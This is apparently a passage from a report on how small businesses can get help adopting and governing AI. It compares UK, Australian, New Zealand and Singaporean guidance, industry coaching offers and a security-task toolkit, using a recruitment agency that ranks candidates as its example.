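Small firms can get more help from people than before, though much of it comes from companies with something to sell. *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, describes a partnership with 17 technology and finance firms that the government announced on 1 December 2026. Microsoft is offering free AI coaching and personal 30-day plans, and a programme supported by Visa's foundation aims to help more than 157,000 small firms in Britain and Ireland. A coach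 from a software company could teach the agency a lot about using AI, but is less likely to advise it to stop using a product.

### Simpler guides elsewhere

The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* begins with instructions, whereas the British draft began with questions. The guide's first practice is to decide who is accountable, and the first step is to give a senior leader overall responsibility for AI governance. The guide also warns that the same tool can carry different risks in different uses, and contrasts drafting marketing emails with assessing job applications. From that comparison, the agency would know where to spend its time. ICAEW complained that the British questions on fairness demanded the same of systems that chase clients for information as of systems that make decisions about people.

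The *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026) from New Zealand's NCSC, which several bodies developed together, covers less ground. It is for small firms that use applications such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and concentrates on data leaks, unreliable or manipulated outputs, and weaknesses in the supply chain. It is worth reading for a recruiter who pastes CVs into a free chatbot, but as a security guide it would be less useful for deciding whether a ranking of candidates is fair.

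In a written answer to Parliament in May 2026, the UK government pointed small firms to a technical standard for securing AI and said it was still deciding whether to add more guidance.

There seems to be no published evidence that firms using any of these AI guides manage AI better. The closest comes from the Cyber Action Toolkit, a free British tool that gives small firms short, tailored security tasks in stages, explains why each one matters and tracks their progress. CyberSmart's *AI Essentials* (2026) cites research with 2,500 users in which this approach was better at encouraging action than static guidance alone. CyberSmart, which sells security services, proposes a similar toolkit for AI and cites FSB figures that suggest a need for one. In those figures, 29% of small businesses named a lack of know-how as a barrier, up from 17% in 2023, and only 4% of those adopting technology had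 received help from a government-funded service.

A toolkit like that could probably teach the first part of the British questionnaire. The manager can finish a task like "Ask each colleague which AI tools they used this week" in a morning. The part on bias is harder to break into such tasks, because somebody would still have to interpret the results.

A government could also do some of the checking for small firms. In March 2026, Singaporean MP Lee Hong Chuang asked whether the state would limit AI grants to companies with a governance framework and whether it would draw up a list of approved vendors, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). With such a list, one competent official could question the ranking tool's vendor on behalf of every agency that uses the tool, and a vendor that ignores a customer with thirty staff would have good reason to reply to the official. The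 agency would still have to check how its own recruiters use the rankings.
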